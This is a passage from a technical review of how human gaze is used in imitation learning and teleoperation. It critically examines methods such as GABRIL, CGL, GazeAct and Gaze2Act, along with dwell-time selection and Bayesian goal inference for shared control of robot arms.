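This method has the advantage of testing whether part of an image affects the features, instead of relying on the size of the activations there. However, the network has to process three images instead of one. The method could also do harm if the operator never looked at the bottle during a reach, because training would then teach the network to treat a sharp bottle and a blurred one alike. Biswas and colleagues called their first driving results preliminary.

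### Why matching gaze might prevent causal confusion

Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a mathematical argument for GABRIL. They divide the scene into causal features s, such as the traffic light, and confounders t, such as the brake light on the dashboard. A policy is robust if changing the confounders from t to t′ does not change its actions:

P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′)).

They assume that the expert's gaze g already has this property:

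P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)).

Next they split the policy into an encoder ψ, which extracts features from the image, and a second part h, which chooses the action, so that π(o) = h(ψ(o)). A function φ turns the features into an attention map. Suppose training succeeds perfectly and φ(ψ(o)) = g. If φ is also invertible, meaning that one can recover the features from the map, then ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g) and

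π(o) = h(φ⁻¹(g)).

The action now depends on the image only through the gaze map. Since the confounders do not affect gaze, they cannot affect the action either.

The proof is correct, but no useful policy could meet its conditions. A driver looks at a traffic light whether it is red or green. If the gaze maps are the same for both, an invertible φ would force the features to be the same too, and the policy could not tell when to stop. At the table, the operator may look at a cup the same way whether its handle points left or right, but the gripper has to approach it differently in each case.

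GABRIL's own φ is not invertible, because it averages the absolute values of the activations across channels. With two channels, activations of (2, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 1) at the same place in the image all give 1. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept this because the encoder has to keep more information than predicting gaze requires. They also point out that a policy that always takes the same action would be robust but useless.

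The extra information could include the confounder. Each activation in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a large activation at the traffic light may also carry information about the dashboard. The argument is a reason to try the method, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

Gaze also does little about the copycat problem, in which a policy that sees several recent frames infers what the demonstrator was just doing and repeats it. This predicts most actions correctly, because an arm that was moving left in the demonstrations usually kept moving left. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design GABRIL for this problem.

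### GABRIL in games and driving

For each of 15 Atari games, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained eight policies per method and played each one 100 times. They then repeated the experiment with a planted confounder, an indicator of the previous action like the one de Haan and colleagues had added to Pong. They calculated the gain for each game as

gain = (method's score − cloning's score) / cloning's score.

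The table gives the average gain over the 15 games.

| Method | Use of gaze | Normal games | With planted confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | Squared error in training | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GRIL | Second output | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| CGL | KL loss in training | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Contrastive | Blurred images in training | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| AGIL | Masked second path | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| ViSaRL | Extra image layer | −11.8% | −1.4% |
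| Gaze-modulated dropout | Dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | None | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | Both | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| GABRIL with OREO | Squared error in training | 21.9% | 29.3% |

GABRIL scored higher than cloning in 12 of the 15 normal games and in 14 of the 15 with the confounder. In the normal games, though, it did no better on average than OREO, which hides randomly chosen objects during training and uses no gaze. GABRIL had an advantage over OREO only with the planted confounder, where one would expect gaze to help. Combining GABRIL with either dropout method worked best.

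Gaze removed only part of the confusion. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL scored lower with the planted confounder than plain behavior cloning did without it.

The abstract gives a much larger number, an improvement about 179% greater than that of other methods. This compares gains over cloning, not game scores, so it doesn't mean that GABRIL nearly tripled the scores. Neither table of results gives 179%. GABRIL gained 13.0% and GRIL, the next best method that adds gaze to the training loss, gained 5.2%, so GABRIL's gain was 150% larger. With the confounder, it was 112% larger.

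Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose ten simulated driving tasks that seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion. GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The contrastive method came second, although it had barely helped in the Atari games. The researchers trained only one policy per method, so some of these differences may come from luck in training. Attention maps suggest that GABRIL changed what the policy used. While waiting to turn left, the GABRIL policy attended to an approaching bicycle and the oncoming cars. The cloned policy's map was harder to interpret.

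### Why CGL gained 95% in one test and 1.4% in another

Saran and Short report that CGL raised scores by 95.1% on average over 20 Atari games, each with 15 minutes of demonstrations. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, the gain was 1.4%. Both papers calculate the gain for each game the same way, so the formula does not explain the difference.

One game's effect on the average explains part of the gap between the two papers' results. In Montezuma's Revenge, CGL raised the score from 100 to 1,200, a gain of 1,100%. The average gain for the other 19 games is about 42%. The choice of games explains little of the remaining gap, because on the 11 games that appear in both papers, CGL gained about 45% in Saran and Short's experiments and about 2% in the later ones.

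The baselines were very different. Saran and Short's cloned policy scored 112 in Demon Attack, and CGL raised this to 205, a gain of 83%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' cloned policy scored 734, so the same 93 points would have been only a 13% gain. They recorded about 77 minutes of play per game themselves, while Saran and Short used the older *Atari-HEAD* data. More data cannot fully explain the difference, since CGL still gained 86.2% when Saran and Short used 300 minutes per game.

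The tests also differed in how well they controlled for chance. Saran and Short tried seven weights for the gaze loss and averaged scores over 30 plays. If they chose the weight by its game score, some of the gain came from picking the best of seven results. They also used gaze maps predicted by a network instead of the recorded gaze. The later comparison, with eight training runs per game, is better evidence of what CGL adds to a reasonably good policy. CGL may still be useful when demonstrations are scarce and the cloned policy is poor.

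Saran and Short also ran a control missing from the original AGIL study, a two-path network whose second path received the plain image. With 300 minutes of data, this network gained 28.4% and AGIL gained 52.3%, so about half of AGIL's gain in that test may have come from its larger network.

#### Learning without recorded actions

Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) works without a record of the demonstrator's actions. The agent first learns from its own play which action turns one frame into the next, then uses this to guess what the demonstrator did. Adding CGL to BCO raised scores by an average of 160.9% with 15 minutes of data and 343.6% with 300 minutes.

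As a control, Saran and Short replaced the gaze maps with maps of what had just moved on the screen. With 300 minutes, the motion maps gained 212.9%, less than the gaze maps did, and the researchers conclude that gaze provides more than motion does. But the difference comes from a single game, Centipede, where gaze gained 4,460% and motion 1,894%. On the other 16 games for which both gains can be calculated, gaze and motion both averaged about 108%. In several games, with both gaze and motion, the policy also got exactly the same score in all 30 plays, which suggests that it was repeating a fixed routine and hardly using the image.

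#### Learning a reward

T-REX learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Its reward network r gives each frame a number, and training makes the total for the better demonstration B higher than the total for the worse one A by minimising

−log [exp Σ r(B) / (exp Σ r(A) + exp Σ r(B))].

A separate agent then learns to maximize that reward. Saran and Short added CGL to the reward network's loss. They believe this was the first use of gaze in deep inverse reinforcement learning.

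Scores rose in 15 of 20 games. With 30 minutes of data, the average gain was 390% and the standard error was 204 percentage points. Much of that average comes from Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 to 37, while plain cloning scored 1,628. The gains in Breakout, from 46 to 387, and Asterix, from 5,023 to 66,445, are more meaningful. But the Asterix agent scored only 17,073 with ten times as much data, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

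#### The planted confounder

Saran and Short also printed the previous action on the game images, which lowered the scores of cloned policies by 47.8% on average and those of CGL policies by 34.0%. With this confounder present, CGL scored an average of 571% higher than cloning, but this average depends on one game, Hero, where cloning fell to 110 points and CGL reached 10,038. Without Hero, the average advantage is 100%.

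The players in *Atari-HEAD* never saw the printed actions, because Saran and Short added them to the recordings afterwards. The text could not have drawn their gaze, so the assumption that confounders do not affect gaze was bound to hold. The experiment shows that a gaze loss can help when people ignore a misleading feature, but it does not test whether they would ignore one on a real dashboard.

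### GazeAct and vision-language-action models

Robots that follow written instructions have a more direct measure of attention. In GazeAct (October 2026), Pani and colleagues read it from the last layer that combines the instruction with the image. If Q represents the instruction, K the image patches, and d the length of the list of numbers for each patch, the policy's attention is

S = softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

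The attention loss is λ · KL(G‖S), where G is the share of the operator's gaze on each patch. This policy can attend to different places in the same image when the instruction changes, which the Atari policies cannot do.

Pani and colleagues trained a large pretrained policy called π0.5 with and without this loss, and tested each version in 100 trials on each of 18 real tasks. Half the trials used the familiar set-up. In the other half, they moved the objects, changed the appearance of nearby objects, or added distractions.

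Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains of 3 to 25 points on all 18 tasks. The largest gain was in picking up a cup and placing it on a plate (39% to 64%), and the smallest was in hitting a nail with a hammer (62% to 65%). The 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap for most single tasks but not for the averages (45.8–50.4% and 56.3–60.8%), and chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain a gain on every task. The intervals do not account for variation between training runs, which would require training each version several times to measure.

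Gaze added 11.0 points in the familiar set-up and 10.0 in the changed one. If it had helped mainly by correcting causal confusion, the gain should have been larger in the changed scenes. Gaze seems instead to have made the policy better at finding and handling objects in general, but no less sensitive to change.

The loss also raised the success rate of another pretrained policy, OpenVLA, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. The gaze data for that test came from people who watched the demonstrations on a screen without controlling the robot.

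#### How much the choice of gaze matters

Any attention loss might help just by making attention less erratic. Pani and colleagues tested this on six of the tasks by changing the map the policy had to match.

| Map the policy had to match | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Uniform over the image | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by a ready-made network | 67.2% |
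| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

The uniform and central maps made the policy worse than using no map, so the benefit depends on where the loss directs attention. Predicted gaze added 7.7 points, compared with 14.0 for recorded gaze, so an engineer with a large dataset and no eye tracker could get about half the benefit with few extra resources.

GazeAct also falls back on a central map when it cannot transfer a gaze point to a wrist camera. Given the poor result for the central map, leaving out the attention loss for those images might work better than training the policy to attend to the centre.

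#### How strong the loss should be

On the same six tasks, λ = 0.001 gave 73.5%, λ = 0.01 gave 58.0%, and λ = 10 gave 38.0%, compared with 59.5% without gaze. A KL loss of 0.69 adds 0.0007 to the total loss when λ = 0.001 and 6.9 when λ = 10. The larger term can easily outweigh the error in the action, and the policy then learns to match the operator's gaze at the expense of moving correctly. It is a little surprising that such a small term helped so much and that making it ten times larger removed the benefit. Since 0.001 was the smallest value tested, an even smaller one might work as well or better.

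The right value of λ depends on the loss. GABRIL used λ = 10 for Atari games and 0.0001 for driving, because the squared error for driving is on a different scale, as are the actions. Engineers therefore have to tune λ for each new system, preferably on trials they don't use for the final result. Pani and colleagues' figures for λ = 0.001 on these six tasks are the same as those in their main comparison, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

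#### Predicted gaze on existing data

An earlier paper from the same group, *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (March 2026), used the same KL loss with predicted gaze only. A network trained on first-person videos estimated where a person would look in each robot image. Average success on four sets of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. On a real robot, success rose from 32% to 44% for placing a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for placing a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for placing several cups in a container.

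Some of the gains were very uneven. On LIBERO-Spatial, success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%, but more than four-fifths of the gain came from two of the ten object positions. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the object was next to the plate, but fell from 100% to 91.3% when it was on a cookie box.

The researchers also checked the predictions against the recorded gaze of people who watched the simulation. They compared the 32 patches that people looked at most, out of about 256, with the 32 that the network ranked highest. The two sets shared roughly 26 patches, or 68.6% of the area they covered together. This is far better than chance, although part of the overlap could come from people's habit of looking near the middle.

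The gap between this paper's 95.5% and GazeAct's 69.6% on LIBERO-Spatial doesn't show that predicted gaze works better, because the policies without gaze already differed by 28 points (85.9% against 57.9%). The comparison within GazeAct is much fairer, and in it recorded gaze did better than predicted gaze on all six tasks.

### GazeVLA and gaze from people's own work

Gaze recordings are scarce in robot data but less so in data from people using their own hands. In *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combined 13 existing first-person video datasets that include hand movement and gaze, totalling more than 150 million frames. They removed saccades and unreliable gaze points, trained a model on the remaining data, and then fine-tuned it on a small amount of human and robot data. The robot data contained no gaze recordings.

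Their loss also adds a gaze error to an action error, but the gaze prediction stays in use after training. The model first predicts a gaze point i from the image o and the instruction l, and then predicts the next actions a from that point, the image, the instruction and the robot's state s:

π(a, i | s, o, l) = π(i | o, l) · π(a | i, s, o, l).

The robot needs no eye tracker, but its policy, unlike GazeAct's, depends on a gaze prediction whenever it acts. If the predicted point lands on the wrong cup, the hand may well reach for that cup. The average error was 11 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, or about 4 cm if the image shows 80 cm of table. That would usually be accurate enough to distinguish two cups 10 cm apart.

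In simulation, GazeVLA succeeded in 49% of trials over six two-armed tasks, compared with 41% for π0.5 and 43% for the foveated policy of Chuang and colleagues. With distracting objects in view, the success rates were 28%, 22% and 14%, respectively. On six real tasks, GazeVLA's success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than π0.5's. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of gaze, because GazeVLA also learned from a large amount of human hand movement. Li and colleagues therefore used the same data to train a version that predicted actions without first predicting gaze. This version did worse in both familiar and new conditions, and it often aligned its hand poorly in precise tasks.

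In another test, changing the instruction but not the image moved the predicted gaze point to the object that the new instruction named. The model had therefore learned more than which objects attract the eye. But like AGIL's gaze network, it could not predict which of two identical cups the operator wanted.

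## Directing a trained policy by gaze while it acts

When an operator tells an agent to "pick up the cup" and there are two identical cups, where she is looking as she gives the instruction can show which one she means. A network that predicts gaze can't provide this information.

She could say "the left cup" instead, which works if she and the robot agree on whose left she means. Longer descriptions are less reliable. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Point What You Mean*, put eight identical bottles on a desk and described one by its position among the others. A policy that received the description picked up the right bottle in 43.3% of trials. The success rate was 94.3% with a box drawn around the bottle in the camera image and a minimal instruction such as "pick up". General vision-language models located the right bottle from the description about 70% of the time, so the description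 was usable, but the robot's policy was worse at turning it into a movement.

### How Gaze2Act uses the target

Gaze2Act builds on GR00T N1.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model. One part of GR00T turns the image and instruction into tokens. Another starts with random numbers and refines them in four steps into a series of movements. The matching between views has already found the target in the robot's image, giving an outline of the object and a point inside it. Zuo and colleagues give the policy this information both as marks on the image and as an extra token.

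The software draws the outline in colour on the camera image, and the instruction becomes "hand over the outlined object". If the robot has to put a bun in a bowl, the bun and the bowl get different colours. When it matters which part of an object the robot touches, the software also draws a gaze map around the gaze point. It leaves the map out when any part will do, because the map could guide the robot's hand to an arbitrary spot.

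The gaze token combines a code for the point's position with a description of the object's appearance, which a vision network computes from a cropped image. If the hand covers the point, the software uses the object's centre instead.

The token enters the part of GR00T that produces movements. Each layer there already uses cross-attention to draw on the image and instruction. Gaze2Act adds a separate path for the gaze token and sums the results:

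h′ = h + Attn(Q, K, V) + Attn(Q, K_gaze, V_gaze).

Here h represents the unfinished movement and the robot's current posture. Q is computed from h, K and V from the image and instruction, and K_gaze and V_gaze from the gaze token using separate weights.

The gaze path ends in a weight matrix that starts at zero, so when fine-tuning begins, the last term is zero and each layer computes what it would have without the new path. The matrix can still learn because its first update depends on the error in the movement and the signal entering the matrix, neither of which has to be zero. The outline, however, changes the image from the start.

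Because attention weights sum to 1, the single gaze token that Zuo and colleagues describe gets all of the weight, whatever Q and K_gaze are. The gaze path therefore adds the same transformed copy of V_gaze to every part of the movement. It works as a learned shift towards the target and does not select anything. The whole addition makes the model about 5% larger.

### Tests on a humanoid robot

Zuo and colleagues tested Gaze2Act with a Unitree G1 humanoid on 15 tasks, with 50 trials per task, and rearranged the objects between trials. They compared it with three methods that used the same GR00T model and training demonstrations but identified the target from a language instruction. Plain GR00T received only the instruction. RoboGround and ControlVLA used other networks to turn the instruction into an outline of the target, which they passed to the policy.

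The table gives average success rates, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Type of task | GR00T | RoboGround | ControlVLA | Gaze2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among similar objects (3) | 27% | 61% | 46% | 94% |
| The same with unfamiliar objects (3) | 26% | 47% | 57% | 87% |
| Choose a transparent cup or bottle (2) | 19% | 28% | 35% | 85% |
| Choose an object and a place for it (2) | 22% | 33% | 43% | 89% |
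| Grasp a given part of a hammer (3) | 21% | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| Hand over a cup or pour from it (2) | 21% | 37% | 41% | 84% |
| All tasks (15) | 23% | 40% | 41% | 83% |

Gaze2Act's advantage varied widely between objects. With similar pieces of bread, it succeeded in 96% of trials, and the other methods succeeded in 18% to 32%. With similar cups, RoboGround did slightly better than Gaze2Act (94% against 92%), a difference of one trial. This result contradicts the paper's claim that Gaze2Act was ahead on every object-selection task. The instruction named the pattern on the cup, and RoboGround evidently used that to find the right one. Gaze helped most when software could not outline the right object from a description.

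The hammer results also differ slightly from the paper's summary. Zuo and colleagues call the neck the hardest part to grasp, and the robot did reach for the correct part less often with the neck (70%) than with the handle (80%). But it completed the task more often with the neck (68%, against 62%). With the handle, more of the failures came after the robot had chosen the correct part.

They then removed parts of the system and counted successes in 60 trials of two tasks.

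| Version | Bread into bowl | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 17 | 15 |
| Marks on the image only | 34 | 28 |
| Gaze token only, random starting weights | 24 | 17 |
| Gaze token only, output starting at zero | 40 | 19 |
| Marks and token | 55 | 39 |

The marks helped more than the token with the hammer, where the hand has to go to an exact place, and the token helped slightly more with the bread. Starting the gaze path at zero made a large difference with the bread but hardly any with the hammer.

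In another 30 trials, the operator chose a different cup after the robot had started to move. Gaze2Act reached and handed over the new cup 14 times, ControlVLA 5 times and RoboGround 4 times. The robot had to find the new cup among similar ones from a very different viewpoint, then abandon its original movement. An operator who changes her mind can therefore expect the robot to fail more often than not. It may be safer to let her stop the arm before choosing again, since the robot does much better when the target doesn't change while it is moving.

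### What the comparison isolates

Gaze2Act used no human gaze in training. Annotators marked the targets in the demonstration videos after they were recorded, and live gaze was used only during the tests. The policy therefore learned to act on whatever was marked, but not to interpret how people look at things.

A mouse click on the robot's camera image could produce the same outline and point without any matching between views. Zuo and colleagues did not compare gaze with a click or a pointing gesture, so their results don't show that gaze is the best way to place a mark. The results are still good evidence that a mark placed by a person works better than one derived from words.

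The way Gaze2Act uses the mark also accounts for some of its lead. In the ten tasks that involved whole objects, it reached for the right object in 93% of trials and completed the task in 89%. ControlVLA reached for the right object in 68% and completed the task in 46%, about two-thirds of the trials in which it chose correctly. If ControlVLA had chosen the right object as often as Gaze2Act, it would have succeeded in about 63% of trials at that completion rate. By this rough estimate, choosing the right object accounts for 17 points of the 43-point gap, and better execution for the rest.

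Yu and colleagues' test of drawn boxes comes closest to the missing comparison between gaze and a click. Across six tasks, the boxes raised success from 32.4% to 92.5%, a gain of about 60 points, which matches Gaze2Act's gain over plain GR00T. The robots and tasks were different, so the match is partly luck, but a gain of this size clearly does not require gaze. The form of the mark also matters. When the researchers moved an egg tray during the task, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials with a box drawn on the image, but in 37% with the same box written as coordinates in the instruction.

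Pointing by hand has been less reliable. *Intuitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that an earlier system by Quintero and colleagues identified the object a person pointed at only 51% to 69% of the time. Our operator's hands are also on the controls, which is the best practical reason to let her choose with her eyes.

Gaze has another advantage when the target moves. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on images with a crosshair at the operator's recorded gaze point. When the robot works alone, a network predicts the gaze point and the software draws the crosshair there. For one task, catching a rolling ball, they trained separate policies with crosshairs from different sources and tested each policy in 50 trials.

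| Position of the crosshair | Success |
|---|---|
| Predicted gaze point | 52% |
| Where the ball should be in 541 milliseconds | 38% |
| Where the ball is now | 12% |
| Random | 10% |
| No crosshair | 14% |

Marking the ball's current position did not help, apparently because the hand has to go where the ball will be, and people look ahead to that place. Clicking on the ball would have the same weakness. Predicted gaze did better than the calculated future position, but the difference could be chance. Neither way of anticipating motion matters much for a stationary cup.

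Zhou and colleagues also used the same recordings to compare the crosshair with the kind of attention loss described in the previous section. Average success over six tasks was 26.3% without gaze, 33.3% with the loss and 56.0% with the crosshair. But they took the loss's weight from an earlier paper rather than tuning it, and GazeAct's results changed drastically with that weight, so a tuned loss might have done better. When they removed the crosshair from the trained policy's images in a bowl-stacking task, success fell from 72% to 58%, still well above the 38% of the policy trained without gaze. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from training with the crosshair, although 50 trials are too few to be sure that removing it lowered success.

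### Voila-A and questions about what the user sees

An earlier system used gaze to settle what a question refers to. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Voila-A*, modified a vision-language model so that a user could look at one of several objects and ask, for example, what colour "it" is. The model compares a query q with a key for each patch of the image, and Voila-A adds a gaze term to the key. In simplified form, the score of patch p is

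q · (kₚ + gₚ) = q · kₚ + q · gₚ,

where kₚ comes from the image and gₚ from the gaze map. Suppose two cups would otherwise score the same, and gaze adds 2 to the left one. The softmax then gives the left cup e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention as the right one. Gaze changes how much each patch counts but leaves the information taken from the patch as it was.

Gaze recordings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so Yan and colleagues trained the model on mouse traces from people who had moved a cursor over a picture while describing it aloud. They thinned the traces to resemble gaze and used GPT-4 to write about 70,000 questions and answers to go with them.

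A scoring model trained on human preferences then rated the answers, with higher scores for better ones. When the question referred to the object only as "it", the original model without gaze scored −1.91 and Voila-A scored −0.79. When the question named the object, the original model scored 0.02. Gaze therefore recovered a little more than half of the score lost to the vague question. Naming the object worked better, but a name can't distinguish between two identical cups. Giving the model the gaze points as a list of coordinates worked badly, as it had with the robot's egg tray, and produced a score of −2.44, which was worse than using no gaze at all.

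Voila-A also did better than two other models on 100 questions recorded with a real eye tracker. However, the researchers kept only 22% of the raw recordings, partly by requiring each question to match the gaze. The test therefore leaves out cases where people asked about one thing while looking at another, which a working system would have to handle.

### GAMMA and ready-made skills

Gaze2Act uses gaze to change a trained policy's movements. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gaze to select from a list of ready-made skills, such as picking up, placing and pouring. Its system, GAMMA, needs no task-specific training.

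The user wears Aria glasses and looks at each relevant object for at least two seconds. Software marks these gaze points on the robot's camera image as numbered dots. A vision-language model identifies the objects near the dots, infers what the user probably wants, and selects the robot's skills and their order. For example, someone who looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave wants the milk inside, but the robot has to open the microwave first. Another program proposes nine ways to grasp the object, and a vision-language model selects one that suits the task, such as a grasp from the side if a lamp hangs overhead.

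The best of five models inferred the intended task correctly in 94% of 30 laboratory scenes and 73% of 45 scenes from the DROID robot dataset. Choosing a grasp was harder, and the best combination of model and prompt was right 67% of the time and took about 15 seconds. These models are now fairly old, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate.

Six students used GAMMA and a simpler gaze panel for four tasks. The panel showed buttons for moving and turning the arm, which moved only while the user looked at one. GAMMA took less than half as much of the users' time and demanded less effort, but its grasps often failed and needed a second attempt. Four of the six preferred the panel, mostly because it gave them more control. Six healthy students are too few to settle what people want, and people who can't use their hands might well choose differently. Still, the result suggests that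 users may not welcome a system that infers their wishes correctly but often fails to carry them out.

GAMMA could also misinterpret the operator's gaze at our table. If she looks at the cup for two seconds and then watches the bottle for two more because it is close to the edge, a model might reasonably infer that she wants the robot to pour.

### When a look is not a command

People use their eyes to see, so a system that acts on gaze risks treating every look as a command. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem. It affects even cooperative users. When Tay and colleagues recorded six people using gaze naturally to show what they wanted, one also kept looking at the robot, probably to check on it.

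The usual remedy is dwell time, where a look counts only if it lasts long enough. *Mind the Gaze* (2025) describes a media player that waits one second before opening a list item, so users have time to read the text. At least 70% of the gaze samples must fall on the item, and the display shows that a selection is under way, so the user can cancel it by looking elsewhere.

Dwell time prevents only some of the mistakes. In tests of a phone interface, *GazeBlend* (2025) found that 41% of selections on the home screen were false when people used dwell time for everything, compared with 5% in the music player. Using eye gestures to move between screens reduced these rates to 21% and 3%. Dwell time can therefore work well on one screen and badly on another, depending on where people's eyes rest.

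A table is probably more like the home screen. In the tea-making study described earlier, people's eyes reached an object about 0.56 seconds before their hands did, so with a dwell time of 0.45 seconds, the look before an ordinary reach could register as a command. GAMMA's two-second dwell time would exclude most such looks but slow every choice. It also wouldn't solve the problem with the bottle, because she may look at it for as long when she is worried about it as when she wants it.

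Riou, Schwab and Berard (2025), in *Interactions par franchissement grâce a un système de suivi du regard*, tried a method in which users select something by moving their gaze across a trigger, so their eyes can rest anywhere else without selecting anything. Novices did about as well with it as with dwell time, and people who had used gaze control before did better. On a robot's camera image, the triggers would have to be somewhere the operator's eyes do not cross during normal work.

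Gaze can also indicate the object while a different signal selects it. In *Eyes on Many*, Bashar, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to confirm a choice. Thirty people in virtual reality headsets selected 6, 8 or 10 orange balls from a grid of 50 by looking at each one and then waiting 450 milliseconds, pinching two fingers together, or saying a word such as "select". Pinching was the fastest and waiting the slowest, while speaking produced the fewest errors. Sixteen people liked waiting best, 12 preferred pinching and 2 preferred speaking, which participants found tedious to repeat for every ball. A robot operator chooses one cup and then watches the arm work for several seconds, so she would mind repetition less than the participants did, but she would mind mistakes more, since a wrong choice in the experiment only turned a ball red.

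Gaze2Act's spoken keyword is therefore a sensible choice, since the operator's looks at the bottle select nothing unless she says the keyword. The system still has to match the keyword to the right look, which is harder because her eyes tend to move on early and speech recognition adds a delay. A designer could reduce mismatches by using the gaze point from when she began to speak. The software that then tracks the chosen cup can also fail, for instance by switching to the other cup when the robot's hand passes in front of both.

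She could easily catch both errors if she saw which cup the robot had chosen. Gaze2Act already draws an outline for the policy, so the software could show her the same outline and wait for a pinch or a button press before the arm moves. This would add about a second per choice. The delay seems worthwhile whenever a wrong movement could break something, but unnecessary when the robot can put the cup back.

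## Inferring the operator's goal and sharing control

A keyword or button press tells the robot which object the operator means, but she has to give one for every choice. In shared autonomy, the robot estimates her goal from what she is already doing, mainly her gaze and commands, and starts to help while she is still steering. Early in a reach, neither may be enough to identify her goal, since she may be looking at a bottle while her hand moves in a direction that suits either of two cups.

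### Combining gaze with commands

The robot's software keeps a belief for every goal g on a list, which is its current estimate of the probability that the operator wants g. When a gaze observation z and a command u arrive, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | z, u) = P(z, u | g) · P(g) / P(z, u).

P(g) is the old belief. P(z, u | g) is the likelihood, or how probable this gaze and this command would be if g were her goal. The denominator is the same for every goal, so it only rescales the results to sum to 1. If gaze and command are independent of each other once the goal is known, the likelihood splits into two factors:

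new belief(g) ∝ old belief(g) · P(z | g) · P(u | g).

Genua and colleagues use this rule with a Gaussian for each likelihood. Other systems calculate the second factor from a model of an operator who usually, but not always, gives good commands. In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni (2022) write this factor as P(u | x, g) ∝ exp(Q_g(x, u)), where Q_g(x, u) measures how good command u is in state x for an operator whose goal is g.

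Suppose the robot could pick up either of two cups or a bottle, and starts by treating each as equally likely to be the operator's goal. The operator looks roughly towards the left cup and steers forward and slightly left.

| | Left cup | Right cup | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of her gaze | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of her command | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
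| Product of the likelihoods | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| New belief | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Belief after a second identical observation | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

The three products add up to 0.43, and dividing each by 0.43 gives the new beliefs. Her command alone would have left the cups at 0.5 and 0.4, so most of the difference comes from her gaze.

The independence assumption is never quite true. People steer towards what they look at, so if the operator glances at the right cup by accident and her hand follows, the rule counts one mistake twice. The rule also treats each observation as independent of earlier ones, although a single look produces many gaze samples. In the table, gaze favours the left cup over the right by 2 to 1. Counting five samples of the same look as five observations would inflate that ratio to 2⁵ = 32 to 1.

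Genua and colleagues soften each update by mixing in the old belief. Rearranged, their rule is

new belief(g) ∝ old belief(g) · [α + (1 − α) · P(z | g) · P(u | g)],

with α = 0.2. The first observation in the table would then give beliefs of 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22. Even a goal with a likelihood of zero keeps a fifth of its old belief before rescaling, so one stray look can't eliminate it.

### A worried look at the bottle

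Suppose instead that the operator first looks at the bottle because she is worried about it. The gaze likelihoods are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and her command is the same as before. The simpler rule gives products of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.08, which normalize to beliefs of 0.29, 0.24 and 0.47. The bottle becomes the most likely goal, although she wants to keep the gripper away from it.

The error comes from the likelihoods, not from Bayes' rule, because they are based on the assumption that people look mainly at what they want to pick up. An engineer could instead count how often people reaching for a cup look at a bottle near the edge. If they look at it half as often as people who want the bottle, the gaze likelihoods might be 0.4 for each cup and 0.8 for the bottle. The beliefs would then be 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18, and the left cup would again be the most likely goal.

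If nobody will ever ask the robot to pick up the bottle, another option is to take it off the list. This leaves the left cup at 0.56 and the right cup at 0.44, but it discards her warning. *Eye gaze for assistive manipulation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2020) proposes using gaze to detect when the user thinks there is a problem with the robot's behaviour, so that the robot can avoid risky actions. At the table, the robot could respond to a look at the bottle by slowing its arm or taking a wider path, without changing its beliefs about the cups.

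### How much control the robot takes

Arbitration has to turn these beliefs into a share of control. Genua and colleagues base the share on entropy, a measure of how evenly the beliefs are spread. With n goals, normalised entropy is

Ĥ = −(1 / log n) · Σ b(gᵢ) log b(gᵢ),

where b(gᵢ) is the belief in goal i. It equals 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The robot's weight is 1 − Ĥ. It starts at 0, rises to 0.37 after the first observation in the table, and reaches 0.63 after the second.

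The operator's worried look at the bottle gives the robot a weight of only 0.04. The bottle is now the most probable goal, but not by much, so the operator keeps almost all the control. This protection weakens if she keeps looking at the bottle and steering as before. After three such observations, the belief in the bottle is 0.73 and the robot's weight is 0.31. Entropy measures only how concentrated the beliefs are, so it can be low even when the most probable goal is the wrong one.

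The software then plans the gripper's position for the next ten time steps. It minimises

Σₖ [ Ĥ · ‖pₖ − p_h,ₖ‖²_Q + w · θₖ + (1 − Ĥ) · Σᵢ b(gᵢ) · ‖pₖ − gᵢ‖²_P ], where k runs from 1 to 10.

Here pₖ is the planned position at step k, p_h,ₖ is the position the operator commands, and gᵢ is the position of goal i. The first term penalises departures from her command. The middle term, with weight w, penalises the angle θₖ between the commanded and planned orientations, though the experiment controlled only position. The last term penalises distance from each goal in proportion to the belief in that goal. The matrices P and Q set how much each distance counts. The plan also has to keep the gripper above a minimum height, at a set distance from obstacles, and within its speed limits. This approach is called model predictive control, since it uses a model to predict what the robot will do and then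 picks the best commands.

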